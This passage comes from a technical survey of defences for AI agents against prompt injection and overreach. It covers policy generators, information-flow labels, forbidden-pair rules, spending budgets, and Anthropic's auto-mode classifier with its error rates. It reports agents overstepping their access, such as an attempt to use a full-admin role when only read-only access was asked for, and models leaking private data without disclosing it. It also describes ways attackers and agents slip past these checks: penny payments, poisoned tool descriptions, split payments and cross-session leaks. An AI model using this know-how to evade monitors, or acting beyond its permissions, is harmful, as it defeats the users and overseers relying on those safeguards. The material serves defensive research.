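On ASB, another benchmark for agent security, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with automatic approval. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it. Shi and colleagues excluded two travel attacks from the AgentDojo tests because these attacks only steer the agent towards a different hotel.

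Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the initial rules, which the model wrote from the user's request before the agent had read anything. The solver contributed nothing to the 1.0% figure, because in that setting Progent accepted every expansion the solver would have flagged. The figure therefore reflects how well the model resisted the attacks when it revised the rules. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the revisions, such as a note telling the model to permit the attacker's tools. These attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly.

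Only 6% of the revisions on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human approver would have had little to do. Most AgentDojo tasks are short and many state their goal in the request, so the share would probably be higher for an agent that works for hours and gets its instructions from a queue of support tickets.

Like Conseca, Progent checks one call at a time. A rule that allows a £50 payment to Dana will allow a second a minute later, unless the model revises the rule in between. But Progent skips the revision after calls that bring in no relevant information, such as sending an email, so the rule could easily remain unchanged after the first payment.

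### Rules prepared for expected purposes

A model that writes rules separately for each task may write different rules for the same request, so a user who asks for the same refund on two different days might get different permissions. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write rules for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The rules had an average similarity of 0.76 and were more alike in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

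Their system, CSAgent, prepares its rules before any user makes a request. While an application is in development, a model goes through its functions, predicts why a user might want each one, and writes separate conditions for each purpose. Developers can review and correct the results. When a request arrives, another model only has to pick the purpose from the list. For a function that deletes files, the rules look like this:

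| Purpose | Conditions for deleting a file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | It is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove one particular file | The user's request mentions it explicitly, and it is not critical to the system |
| Organise many files | It is a confirmed duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

In effect, CSAgent takes a fixed rule, f(tool, arguments, records), and adds the purpose of the request as another input. This is enough to distinguish a refund to Dana from a payment to Dana during an inbox summary. But someone has to anticipate refunds as a purpose and write a condition that compares the payment with recent incoming ones. If no purpose fits, CSAgent blocks the call, then asks the user or tells the agent to plan again. The Android applications in the tests had rules for an average of about 150 purposes each, so developers have a lot to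 review even with a model's help.

On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.0%. However, it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed during attacks, from 53.8% to 35.5% overall and from 64.8% to 18.1% in the Slack setting. Gong and colleagues explain that CSAgent refused actions that depended on emails and web pages, which they had marked as untrusted. Their test also ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could have approved the call. NOMOS also lost the most utility in the Slack setting, probably for the same reason.

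### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The refund's permitted recipient and amount depend on the transaction history, which nobody has read when the task begins. A tool list for this task would contain list_transactions and send_money, but as Tiffany and colleagues point out, that list would allow any payment to any account. Fixed conditions on the arguments don't solve this, because the generator has to write them before the agent reads that Dana sent £50.

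Sapien's permission language therefore describes whole sequences of calls and lets later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. It extends regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in text, and applies them to tool calls:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a . b | First a, then b |
| a + b | Either a or b |
| a* | Any number of calls to a, including none |
| a ∥ b | Both a and b, with their steps in any mixture |
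| a@x | Make call a, and store its arguments and result as x |
| PREDICATE(p) | The argument must pass the test p, a short Python function |
| defer(g) | A gap to fill in during the run |

A call may run only if the calls so far, followed by the new one, form the start of a sequence that the policy describes. Agent-C uses a similar test to enforce a shop's standing rules, whereas in Sapien a model writes the rules for each request.

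In this style, a permission for the refund could look like this:

```
list_transactions@tx .
  send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
             amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def incoming():
    return [t for t in tx.result
            if t.incoming and t.days_ago <= 7]

def is_sender(account):
    return any(t.sender == account for t in incoming())

def is_amount(amount):
    return any(t.amount == amount for t in incoming())
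```

The top part allows one call to list_transactions followed by one call to send_money. The functions below it search the stored transactions for payments the user received in the past seven days. The recipient must be the sender of one of those payments, and the amount must match one of them.

Suppose the history shows that Dana sent the user £50 four days ago, and that the user paid her landlord £900 yesterday. Sapien would then decide as follows:

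| Calls so far | Next call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | list_transactions | Allow | The sequence starts with this call |
| list_transactions | send_money, £50 to Dana | Allow | Dana sent money last week, and £50 is an amount she sent |
| None | send_money, £50 to Dana | Refuse | The agent hasn't read the transactions |
| list_transactions | send_money, £400 to Vance | Refuse | Vance sent the user nothing |
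| list_transactions | send_money, £900 to Dana | Refuse | The £900 was an outgoing payment |
| list_transactions, then £50 to Dana | send_money, £50 to Dana | Refuse | The sequence has ended |

The first two rows show the steps of the permitted refund. Progent could miss the case in the last row because the second payment has the same arguments as the first.

This policy can still be exploited because Sapien's language tests each argument separately, so the policy doesn't require the sender and the amount to come from the same transaction. Suppose Vance sends the user a penny, the trick Yu and colleagues warned about. Vance is now one of last week's senders, and £50 is one of last week's amounts, so a £50 payment to Vance passes both tests.

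One way to close the hole is to have incoming() return an empty list unless it finds exactly one payment. Vance's penny would then block every refund, including Dana's. That is inconvenient, but the user would notice and could ask again, naming Dana. This rule also fits the original request better, since "the person who sent me money" implies there was only one.

### Keeping track of where the agent is

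Sapien enforces a policy by compiling it into a finite automaton. Each state represents a point in the sequence, and each arrow between states is a permitted call with its conditions. The refund policy needs three states, one before the list, one after the list and one after the payment.

Sapien also has to keep track of stored results, and sometimes it can't immediately determine which part of a task a result belongs to. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme to accounting and answer a question from Bob. Both parts begin with an email search, and the agent may do them in either order.

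When the agent searches for "Bob", Sapien keeps two possible records, one that counts the search towards the invoice and another that counts it towards Bob's question. After a search for "Acme", there are still two records. In one, the "Bob" result counts towards the invoice and the "Acme" result towards Bob's question, and in the other they are swapped. The agent then tries to forward message 9. The policy's test for an Acme invoice passes in only one record, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other record. The agent's reply must then fit the result of the search for "Bob". Sapien refuses a call only if it fits none of the remaining records.

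This gives the agent some freedom in how it works, which it needs because the policy's author can't predict every search term. The enforcer has to be more complicated than one for a fixed list, but it is still ordinary code. It always reaches the same decision for a given policy, history and call, unless the policy includes a question for a model.

### Permissions for "do the tasks on my list"

Some requests contain almost no information about what the agent should do. If Bob tells his assistant to do the tasks on his to-do list at todo.io/bob, the only predictable call is the one that fetches the page. After that, any tool might be appropriate. Conseca's model would have to predict the necessary permissions before the agent reads the list. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe such requests as a basic limit of their design and give the example of an agent that must carry out the tasks in a manager's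 email. Progent would handle the list by proposing an expansion of the agent's permissions.

Sapien leaves a gap in the policy:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first, the agent can only fetch this page. Sapien stores the result as "todo", and the agent must then call a special action to fill the gap. A short function, gen_todo, puts the page's text after the words "Do these tasks:", and the policy generator treats the combined text as a new request. The generator writes a policy for the listed tasks, and Sapien inserts it into the gap.

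In the example, the list has two items: forward Acme's invoice to accounting, and email Alice a summary of notes.md. The new policy allows the agent to mix the steps of the two jobs, but it must read each source before it sends anything. It can make at most two calls that change something, one to forward an email to accounting and one to email Alice, both at fixed addresses. Without the gap, the policy would have had to allow every tool once the agent had read the page.

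The generator now reads a web page, although the design is supposed to keep it away from outside content. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that Bob has delegated his instructions to the page, as if he had typed its contents into his request. Permissions that match the page are therefore closer to what he wants than permission to do anything.

### Narrow questions for a model

A short function can check that an email goes to Alice, but it can't check whether the body is a faithful summary of notes.md. For conditions like this, a Sapien policy can send a yes-or-no question to a language model. The model receives only the document and the proposed email, and it judges only that condition, not whether the whole action is safe.

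A prompt injection in notes.md might still cause this model to approve a bad summary. But the other conditions don't depend on the model's answer, so the agent can send only one email, and only to Alice.

How much this limits the damage depends on which argument the model is asked to judge. If the user says "reply to whoever complained about the delivery", the policy may need a model to decide which sender qualifies. An attacker who fools the model can choose where the reply goes, and the remaining conditions only limit the agent to one reply. It is safer to check the recipient with code wherever possible and use the model only for the message text.

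*ActGov* (2026) restricts its model in a similar way. Each task has a basic set of permitted tools, and further rules apply to their use. The model only supplies particular facts for those rules, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email, and does not judge the call as a whole.

### Is a model guarding a model?

One objection to this approach is that a language model writes the shield's rules, even though the shield exists because language models are unreliable and attackers can manipulate them.

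Tiffany and colleagues reply that the generator works under much safer conditions than the agent. It receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker who controls an email or a web page cannot reach it. It also has the short, well-defined job of translating one request into one policy, whereas an agent may drift from its goal over dozens of steps or improvise when something goes wrong. They compare this design to a traditional program that reads its command-line options and gives up the privileges it won't need before processing data from the network.

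Enforcement does use untrusted data, but only as input to tests the generator has already written. Vance can get his name into the transaction history by sending a penny, but he can't remove the requirement that the recipient appear there.

Deriving permissions from the user's task works well against an attacker who controls only what the agent reads. It is weaker in Progent because the model reads tool results when it revises the rules. Protection during those revisions comes from the solver and from whoever approves expanded permissions.

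Even for Sapien, the reply depends on the request and the documentation containing no text from an attacker. Users often paste things into their requests. If someone writes "answer this email for me" and pastes it in, the generator receives the sender's words as part of the user's request.

Tool documentation is a risk when the tools come from outside developers. Sapien assumes that tools behave as their documentation describes, but a plug-in's developer writes both the tool and its description. In Progent's results on ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the model included them in the permissions. Handwritten rules, based on more knowledge of which tools to trust, stopped all the attacks.

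The reply also does little to address the risk of a model with goals of its own. Sapien's guarantee holds for any base policy the agent has, but it assumes that the generator is properly trained and follows its instructions.

### Where the permissions can still be wrong

Even if attackers can't reach the generator, it can write the wrong permissions. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" could reasonably include replying, forwarding and deleting, so the generator has to allow all of these or risk breaking the task. A request that looks specific can also be ambiguous. If a user says "reply to Bob" and her inbox contains emails from two Bobs, Sapien allows a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker who chose the name for that purpose. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify before generating a policy, but Sapien doesn't do this yet.

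The generator can also misread a clear request or guess wrongly about data it hasn't seen. In one test, a user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", but the database called it "London Luxury", so the policy's check failed and blocked legitimate work. In another case, the policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but did not restrict the new recipient, so a hijacked agent could have redirected the payment to anyone. The user will probably notice when a task fails, but may never notice a missing condition unless someone exploits it.

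Sapien's generator writes a draft policy and then checks it against a list of common mistakes, which should catch some errors. In tests, agents with Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents without it. But each of those tests used the same model for the agent and the generator, so both may misread a task in the same way. If the model takes "last week" to mean the past seven days and the user meant Monday to Sunday, the agent may refund the wrong person and the policy will allow it.

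A user can read the policy before the agent starts, and Conseca helps by giving a reason for each rule. However, the rules for Alice's urgent emails show that a rule's explanation can be reasonable even when its condition does something else. The recipient rule would allow eve@work.com.example.net, and most users of an email assistant don't have the skill to see that.

A to-do list that someone else can edit is the hardest case. If an attacker adds "pay R. Vance £400" to Bob's list, the generator will write a permission for that payment, and the enforcer will correctly allow it. Tiffany and colleagues reply that such an attacker doesn't need prompt injection, since he can write the task he wants. They are right, and a human assistant working from the same list might pay Vance too. They assume in their worst-case analysis that a gap filled from attacker-controlled text permits every tool call.

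A designer can limit the damage with standing rules that apply to every task. Progent supports such rules, and its task-specific rules cannot allow a call that a standing rule forbids. For example, a standing rule could forbid payments above £100, so that a poisoned list could not lead to the £400 payment. But it would also block Bob's own payments above £100, and Vance could still ask for £90.

The argument about delegation is also weaker when several people have written the page. Bob may trust his own list without trusting the comments underneath it, and a manager's email may quote a long thread that includes a customer's message. Bob delegated his instructions to one author, but the generator receives all the text together. To apply his choice, the shield would need information about who wrote each line.

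## Checking where a call's data came from and what calls do together

Suppose a user tells her assistant, "pay the £120 invoice Priya emailed me". The task needs send_money. But the inbox also contains an email from R. Vance, who claims that Priya has changed banks and gives his own account number as hers. If the assistant pays £120 into that account, it has used a permitted tool, once, with a valid account number and the right amount. The call is wrong only because the account number came from Vance rather than Priya.

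### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records, and one customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

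The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to indicate which it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which would have required the customer to hand over his own capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

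In the invoice example, the assistant is the deputy. It pays with the user's credentials, but Vance supplies the recipient, and the bank sees only a valid request from its customer. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's confused deputy problem differs from the original because the attacker's request arrives inside a document and the response depends on a model whose behaviour varies. Vance only has to send an email, while Hardy's customer had to run the compiler himself.

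A capability such as "payee 3" works if the user has paid Priya before. A new payee has no capability yet, so the assistant has to copy an account number from an email, and the shield has to check which email the number came from.

### Labelling values by source

Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels to it. In the scheme described in Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, everything the agent reads gets an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as public or a list of permitted readers. Anything derived from that data inherits its labels.

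If a value depends on several others, it takes the strictest of their labels:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Here ⊔ picks "untrusted" over "trusted" and "secret" over "public". A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted.

For the invoice, the shield can keep a more detailed label that names the source:

| Event | What the shield records or decides |
|---|---|
| The user makes her request | "Priya" and £120 come from the user |
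| The agent looks up Priya | Her email address comes from the user's contacts |
| The agent opens Priya's email | The account ending in 41 comes from the email the user mentioned |
| The agent opens Vance's email | The account ending in 87 comes from a stranger |
| The agent calls send_money, £120 to the account ending in 87 | Refuse, because a stranger supplied the recipient |
| The agent calls send_money, £120 to the account ending in 41 | Allow |

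Tracing an argument in a call to its source is the difficult part, because a language model writes each argument as new text that doesn't show where the value came from.

### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) solves this by comparing values. As in Sapien, a separate model writes the permissions from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. This model works from a reviewed list of tools that marks which arguments carry authority, such as a payment's recipient. It never receives a plug-in's description of itself, so that description can't influence the permissions.

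Each permission names a tool, a maximum number of uses and a rule for every argument:

- An attested argument must equal a value from the user's request or from a trusted record.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a particular earlier call, in a field that the permission specifies.
- A free argument carries no authority, so the agent can choose it.

For the invoice, the amount would be attested and the recipient would be derived from Priya's email. Ordinary code checks each call against these rules. The check works better the more precisely the permission specifies the source. If the permission only requires the recipient to appear in the output of read_inbox, Vance's account number also passes.

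If the first set of permissions omits a step that the task needs, another isolated model reviews the missing permission. If that model approves it, the agent can propose the call again.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded, no shield | Attacks that succeeded, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no shield | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
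|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in data the agent reads | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB: planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The argument checks provide much of the protection. On ASB with Llama 3.3, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. The reviews during the run mainly help the agent finish its work. Without them, it completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no shield.

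The reviews are also vulnerable. AgentLAB's attacker spreads instructions over several records until the harmful call looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may then approve an overly broad permission.

In a separate test of 285 unauthorised calls, ToolFence allowed five, all from the same banking task. In that task, the user gave the attacker's account number in her request as that of her new landlord. Checking where the data came from cannot catch this, because the number came from the user.

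### Private data in a permitted call

Labels can also stop private data from being sent out. An assistant may need to see the user's income for one purpose, but it shouldn't be allowed to put that income into every form it fills in.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer for a synthetic customer. The models could see the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. Most sessions included a memo, written as if by an attacker, with the claim that the launch review required these details. The strictest privacy policy was an instruction not to share the details and to ignore any memo to the contrary.

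The models copied at least one protected detail into the tool call in 60 of 120 sessions. They did so in 40 of the 90 sessions with a visible privacy rule, and in 8 of 30 under the strictest policy. All eight of those leaks came from Claude models, but each model had only six sessions per policy, so this is weak evidence about which model is safer. The experiment used a single scenario and sent nothing to anyone.

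Someone relying on the agent's explanations would have missed many of these leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions without mentioning that they were making an exception to the policy.

Dong and colleagues therefore propose a monitor that decides whether to allow each flow of data by five facts:

allow(source, datum, purpose, destination, field)

The monitor takes the purpose from the active task and the destination from the tool's registration, so neither the memo nor the agent can change them. It then searches every argument for protected values. It might allow the customer's income in the income field of a loan application but block it in a marketing call. Developers can also register derived values, so if a program turns an income of $175,000 into the label "premium", the monitor can treat that label as income data.

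Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on 24 prepared calls. It blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. This shows that the code works as intended on those calls, but it doesn't show how many leaks the monitor would catch from a live agent.

### Paraphrases and spreading labels

The monitor misses paraphrases. If the agent writes that a customer "earns well into six figures", the call contains no protected value, so the monitor lets the data out. ToolFence, by contrast, can block legitimate payments. If Priya writes her account number with spaces and the agent removes them, ToolFence finds no exact match and refuses the payment. Exact matching therefore fails safely when the argument must come from a trusted source, but not when the shield checks for private data.

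Comparing outputs doesn't easily reveal a disguised leak either. Dong and colleagues varied a customer's income and checked whether the calls changed. Nearly every pair of calls differed, but so did every pair made with the same income, because the model worded them differently each time. They found no evidence that income had influenced the calls.

The cautious alternative is to assume that everything the agent has read may influence everything it writes. This covers paraphrases, but labels soon spread to the whole session. After the assistant reads one stranger's email, every later argument is labelled untrusted, and every message is secret once it has opened the user's bank records, so it can do very little for her.

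The Dual LLM pattern avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Simon Willison proposed the pattern in 2023, and the systems CaMeL and FIDES implement it.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program. For the invoice, it might look like this:

```
email = find_email(sender=priya, about="invoice")
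account = extract(email, "account number")
send_money(recipient=account, amount=120)
```

A second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the account number. An interpreter runs the program and tags the number with its origin. The planning model never sees the email, so Vance can't add a step to the program. He might still supply a wrong account number if the program searched the whole inbox for Priya's, so send_money also needs a rule about which tags it accepts.

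Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on their benchmarks with Qwen3-max. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 43.1% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without a shield. It took an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 without a shield and 10.3 with ToolFence. These figures come from the developers of a competing system, so an independent test would be useful. Part of the drop in completed tasks is probably unavoidable with a fixed program, because in some tasks, such as Bob's to-do list, the next step appears only in text that the planner isn't allowed to read.

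On the other benchmarks, attacks against CaMeL succeeded in 10.4% of cases on ASB, 12.3% on MCPTox and 35.2% on AgentLAB. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a further weakness in CaMeL's programs, which use a restricted form of Python. Features inherited from Python, such as error handling, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. A simpler language designed for security would make such proofs easier.

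FIDES uses labels and also hides certain tool results from the planner. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, where it checks the labels before a sensitive tool runs.

FIDES guarantees a form of confidentiality called explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent copies or computes with, but not everything an outsider could infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent replies to Vance only when the user's balance is above £10,000, the reply reveals something about her balance even if it contains only the word "thanks".

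### Calls that are harmful together

Reading a private file and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that does both can leak the file. A shield without labels to track the file's contents can still restrict which kinds of call occur in the same session. Schneider's rule against sending after reading is a simple example.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, extends this to a list of forbidden pairs. The shield sorts tools into action types, such as "read" and "send outside", and records the set H of types that the agent has used in the session. If X is the list of forbidden pairs, the shield refuses a call of type a whenever

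{h, a} ∈ X for some h in H

If every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair in X, and the shield checks calls one at a time, then no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome, because the shield would have refused the call that completed the pair. Writing a complete list of pairs is much harder than proving this. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the full list stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded.

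Some leaks take more than two steps. An agent could read a private file, copy its contents elsewhere and then send them in an internal message. A list that forbids only the sequence of reading a file and then sending an outside message would miss this, so Muruaga adds rules for longer sequences in a given order.

Pair rules can also block legitimate tasks. If the user asks for an emailed summary of a private report, the agent must both read the report and send an email. Muruaga's system can lift the rule for that session when the user's request explicitly authorises both. The rule then no longer stops the agent from sending the report to someone else, so another rule has to check the recipient.

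To test the system without relying on the model's resistance to attacks, Muruaga simulated a full compromise. In 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the test harness inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call. None of the attacks that sent data or money out succeeded with the shield, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the setting. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated records.

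Eighteen attacks still succeeded:

| What the attack did | Cases | Why the shield allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Created a calendar event | 12 | The user's task also allowed "write" actions |
| Changed a scheduled payment | 2 | The user's task also allowed "write" actions |
| Deleted a file | 4 | The list did not forbid reading and deleting in one session |

Fourteen of these failures happened because the shield checked the type of action but not its details. It could not distinguish the calendar event the user wanted from the attacker's. Checking the arguments, as ToolFence does, might have helped. Adding the missing pair would have stopped the four deletions, but it would also block an honest request to read some files and delete the outdated ones.

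In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shield reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points. The loss was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some blocked calls.

The simulated attacker was also fairly simple, since it inserted its call at a fixed point and didn't adapt to refusals. A more patient attacker could have the agent read a file in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga tested this and the shield allowed it, because its record of past actions doesn't carry over between sessions.

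Even a complete list of forbidden calls wouldn't control what the agent can infer. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a user's calendar, location, emails and contacts, and infers a relationship that no single source reveals. If the assistant mentions the relationship in an ordinary reply to a colleague, the shield has no private value to match, and a pair rule strict enough to stop the reply would stop most other replies too.

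### Small calls that add up

A rule against payments above £100 still allows ten payments of £90. In general, a limit of c per call permits a total of n × c over n calls, so a shield that keeps no count across calls can't limit the total. Similarly, a filter that blocks anything shaped like a 16-digit card number won't stop an agent from sending the number in four emails of four digits each.

A running total solves the payment problem. If the agent has already spent S and the budget is B, the shield allows a payment of a only if

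S + a ≤ B

The shield also has to reserve the money before the payment runs. Otherwise, if £60 remains and two £50 payments arrive together, both checks may pass. ToolFence similarly enforces its limits on the number of uses by reserving a use before the call, returning it if the call definitely didn't run, and keeping it reserved if the outcome is unknown.

An agent can also get round the limit by delegating work to sub-agents. In Muruaga's system, a sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used and can never receive a larger budget than its parent's. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can therefore do no more than its parent could. But the proof covers only one sub-agent and its parent at a time. If two sub-agents both start with £60 remaining and count separately, they can spend £120 between them, so the shield needs to keep one total for all of them.

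A budget limits the loss but doesn't identify which payments are wrong. With a budget of £200, Vance may still get £200, and the shield may then refuse the user's own electricity bill because his payments have used up the budget. If the total resets every session, Vance can try again in the next one, whereas a monthly total has to be large enough to cover the rent. One option is to set a small monthly budget for new payees and a separate, larger one for existing payees.

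## Leaving the decision to a person or a classifier

Some calls pass every rule but are still doubtful. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up my old branches", and the agent proposes to delete eleven branches from the server her team uses. The tool is permitted, the branch names come from a real listing, and she asked for a deletion. But she may have meant only the copies on her own machine, and no rule written in advance can determine which she meant. The harness can prompt her for a decision or have a second language model evaluate the call.

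### Approval fatigue

Asking the user may be a weak safeguard, even though she knows what she meant. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in March.

If 97% of the proposed commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. A more telling figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. The two rates measure different things, since people can reject a plan just because they dislike the approach. Still, users seem to engage with an occasional question about their own goals and to pay less attention to the fortieth question about a shell command, a loss of attention called approval fatigue. Some users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks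 switched off.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

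Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews calls in auto mode. Subtracting the published counts from one another gives the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

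Adding these testers as a second check would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

The setting was artificial, and the testers had no project of their own at risk. A developer would probably read more carefully if the command named her own production database. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

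The gap is so large that these limits probably don't change which reviewer does better when a user has dozens of prompts to click through. However, 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer who knows she is about to change a live system. The programmer Simon Willison, who proposed the Dual LLM pattern, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

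Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so if they tend to choose manual approval for risky work, this comparison will make it look worse than it is.

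### How the auto mode classifier works

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, the company announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. The design, which Anthropic described in March, sorts calls into three tiers:

| Tier | Calls | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that only read, and calls that match a user's narrow allow-rules | They run without review |
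| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | They run without review, because version control lets the user inspect the changes later |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and files elsewhere on the machine | The classifier decides |

In the third tier, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Any call it allows then runs. If it blocks a call, it judges the same input again in the second stage, with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is needed only occasionally.

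Anthropic tried several inputs for its classifier before settling on only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when the input also included the agent's explanations and the tools' results, perhaps because a longer transcript gives the agent's own account more influence. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

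Withholding the results means the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. By August, Anthropic had begun to give the classifier selected facts about the environment. The classifier now receives a repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes to it. Before the agent uploads code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

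The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs and bypassing code review. Users can add rules, exceptions and a list of services they trust. Under these instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the call because the role went far beyond the request.

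When an agent delegates work to a sub-agent, its instructions take the place of the user's messages in the sub-agent's session, so a classifier given only that session would treat all of those instructions as authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the handoff, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It reviews the sub-agent's actions again before the main agent receives the results, in case a prompt injection hijacked the sub-agent while it was working.

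### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of calls:

| Test set | Size | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

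The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. A team that could tolerate many more interruptions might prefer the first stage alone.

The 17% rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed nine, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

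The interval also assumes that the 52 actions are a random sample of overeager actions, but an action entered the set only if an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may well be harder for a classifier to spot too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic says the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the approval covers the full effect of the action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

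### Later tests by outsiders

Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. On a second set that Anthropic never received, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes the attacks Apollo had shared, so the rate on unseen attacks may be higher.

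Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks tuned against an older Claude model:

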